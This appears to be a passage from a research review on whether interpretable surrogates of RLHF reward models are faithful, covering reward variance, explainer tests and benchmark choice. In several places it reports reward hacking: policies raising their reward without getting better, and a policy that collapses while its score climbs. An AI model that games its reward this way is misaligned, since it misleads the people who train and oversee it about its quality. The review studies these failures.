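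*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) raises two difficulties that would also apply to such a surrogate. Lists of principles that reproduce the preferences equally well can differ substantially in content, so a high score doesn't establish that the principles are the right ones. Different language models can also interpret the same principles differently. A tree gives the same output whoever runs it, but a list's output depends on the language model that applies it, so any fidelity score is for the list and that model together.

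Several other methods use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activations as a small number of active features that people can often label. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, a reward model that computes its score from such features. SARM learned from human preferences rather than by reproducing another reward model. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark where a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four, SARM scored 73.8, compared with 73.1 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model, and 84.1 for the best model. A reward model can therefore be easier to read without being much less accurate, but SARM's features still come from a large network, and only the last step of its calculation is simple.

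*SparseRM* (2025) also builds a preference model from sparse features. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, four of its ten leading features had labels directly related to whether a statement is correct, but others did not, including one labelled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features inside an existing reward model and tests them by altering the preference data. *reward-lens* (2026) traces a score back to components of the network and was tried on two reward models with about 695 pairs of responses each. *SAFER* and *reward-lens* both study the reward model itself, but neither yields a separate scoring rule whose outputs could be compared with the model's.

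### An explanation scored against the reward model

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, come closest to measuring fidelity. They trained a language model to explain why a given reward model preferred one response to another, using short statements such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". They then ran two tests on 300 pairs of responses that were not in the explainer's training data.

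In the first test, another language model read one statement and both responses and chose the response that should score higher based on that statement alone. In the second test, a language model added the described behaviour to the losing response and removed it from the winning one, and the reward model scored both rewrites. A statement passed if the losing response's score rose and the winning response's score fell. The table gives the results for one of the three reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

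| Source of the explanation | Matches the preference | Passes both rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 74.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before feedback from the reward model | 73.6% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after feedback | 91.6% | 48.4% |

The 91.6% is not comparable with a tree's pairwise agreement, because the explainer was told which response won and only had to describe a difference consistent with that result, whereas a surrogate has to predict the winner. The rewriting test is more informative about what the score depends on, and even the best explainer failed it more often than it passed. A statement passed if both rewrites moved the score in the right direction, however slightly. If each rewrite had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, a quarter of the statements would have passed.

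In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. It gave 4.8 to a response that reached 24 in numbered steps and 2.4 to one that simply answered 4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first response lowered its score by 3.6. A faithful surrogate would also have to score this wrong answer higher when it includes the steps.

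He and colleagues also merged the statements for 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B. A list like this could be applied to new pairs without knowing the winner, but the preferences would first need weights. One is for direct answers with little digression, and another is for answers that go beyond the question to give background and implications, so the unweighted list could be used to explain either outcome.

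### Whether agreement predicts the result of training

A surrogate with high pairwise agreement may still train a language model differently than the original reward model would. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. Training raises the probability of responses that score above average for their prompt. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the reward model orders them perfectly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

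Razin and colleagues' main experiment resembles distillation, although the copies were not readable. They used ArmoRM, a reward network, as the standard and trained five other networks on its preferences. The training pairs came partly from the policy, the language model Pythia-2.8B, and partly from responses stored in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They also made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing their variances.

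| Reward | Reward variance | Agreement with ArmoRM, policy's responses | Agreement with ArmoRM, stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

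The squeezed reward agreed with ArmoRM on every pair, but training on it raised ArmoRM's score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate networks. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with agreement on the policy's responses and −0.51 with agreement on stored responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

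The negative correlations come from only six rewards, one of which was designed to combine perfect agreement with low variance, so they don't mean that agreement is harmful. Among the other five, agreement on the policy's responses and variance rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Razin and colleagues also note that the relationship depends on which reward models are included. Agreement matters more as training continues. A network that is only partly accurate can produce faster gains at first, but the true reward then levels off or falls.

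Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to preserve the correct order. That is right for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal there. It isn't enough for RLHF, which usually maximises

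average score − κ × (divergence from the initial policy)

where κ is a positive number that limits how far the policy may move. With the usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(r/κ). Take the responses with scores of 5.0 and 5.2, and suppose both are equally likely at first and κ = 0.1. The best policy chooses the second 88% of the time. With a surrogate that shrinks the gap to 0.02, the figure is 55%, although the order is the same. The prompt's offset cancels out, but the scale of the rewards does not unless κ changes with it. EPIC and pairwise agreement both ignore scale, so neither can detect this difference.

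A small tree could lose variance more abruptly. If all the likely responses to a prompt fall in the same leaf, the tree's reward variance for that prompt is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Comparing the spread of the tree's centred scores with that of the reward model's would reveal the problem.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Later studies find the same gap between accuracy and training results, but with different causes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models, which write a justification before choosing a response.

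| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with an unsound reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |

When Lai and colleagues used each reward model to train the same language model, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, even though its reward rose steadily both times. They attribute the collapse to correct choices made for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Training can then produce more bullet points without more sympathy. The comparison does show that benchmark accuracy is not a sufficient test, but it can't establish the cause of the collapse, because the two reward models differ in other ways and another language model judged which reasons were sound.

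*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a reward model that writes a rubric for each instruction and grades responses against it. Further training of the part that writes the rubrics improved preference accuracy but made the rubrics less faithful, and higher accuracy did not always lead to better policies. Refining a surrogate list of rules to maximize its agreement with the reward model may likewise make the rules less trustworthy as descriptions.

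The result also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well, but training could go much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model varied from one policy to another. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, so variance can't replace agreement either.

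### Stored responses or the policy's own

As in control tasks, the choice of test data can reverse a comparison. Among Razin and colleagues' five trained networks, the one trained without any responses from the policy had the highest agreement on UltraFeedback's stored responses (0.762) but the lowest on the policy's own responses (0.587). They report that networks with this pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better.

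A fixed benchmark lets everyone use the same pairs, and its labels can come from careful human work. But its pairs often contrast a good response with a clearly bad one, which makes agreement easy. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, the judge's accuracy was 66% when the reference labels were close and 94% when they were far apart. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its pairs, built around individual users' preferences, predict the results of best-of-N sampling and training better than other benchmarks' pairs do, so the choice of pairs matters among benchmarks too.

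Testing a surrogate on the policy's own responses takes little extra work. The language model writes several responses to each training prompt, and the reward model and the surrogate score them all. Deciding when to test is harder, because the responses change as training proceeds.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how much disagreement between two scorers can grow during training. The researchers trained language models to satisfy rubrics, then had two judge models check the responses to 3,657 prompts against criteria written by physicians. Doubao-lite came from the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from a different family. The share of criteria that Doubao-lite marked as satisfied and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5% before training to between 44.1% and 46.2% after training in three runs. Neither judge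 is a surrogate of the other, but a surrogate tested only on responses from before training could miss a similar increase.
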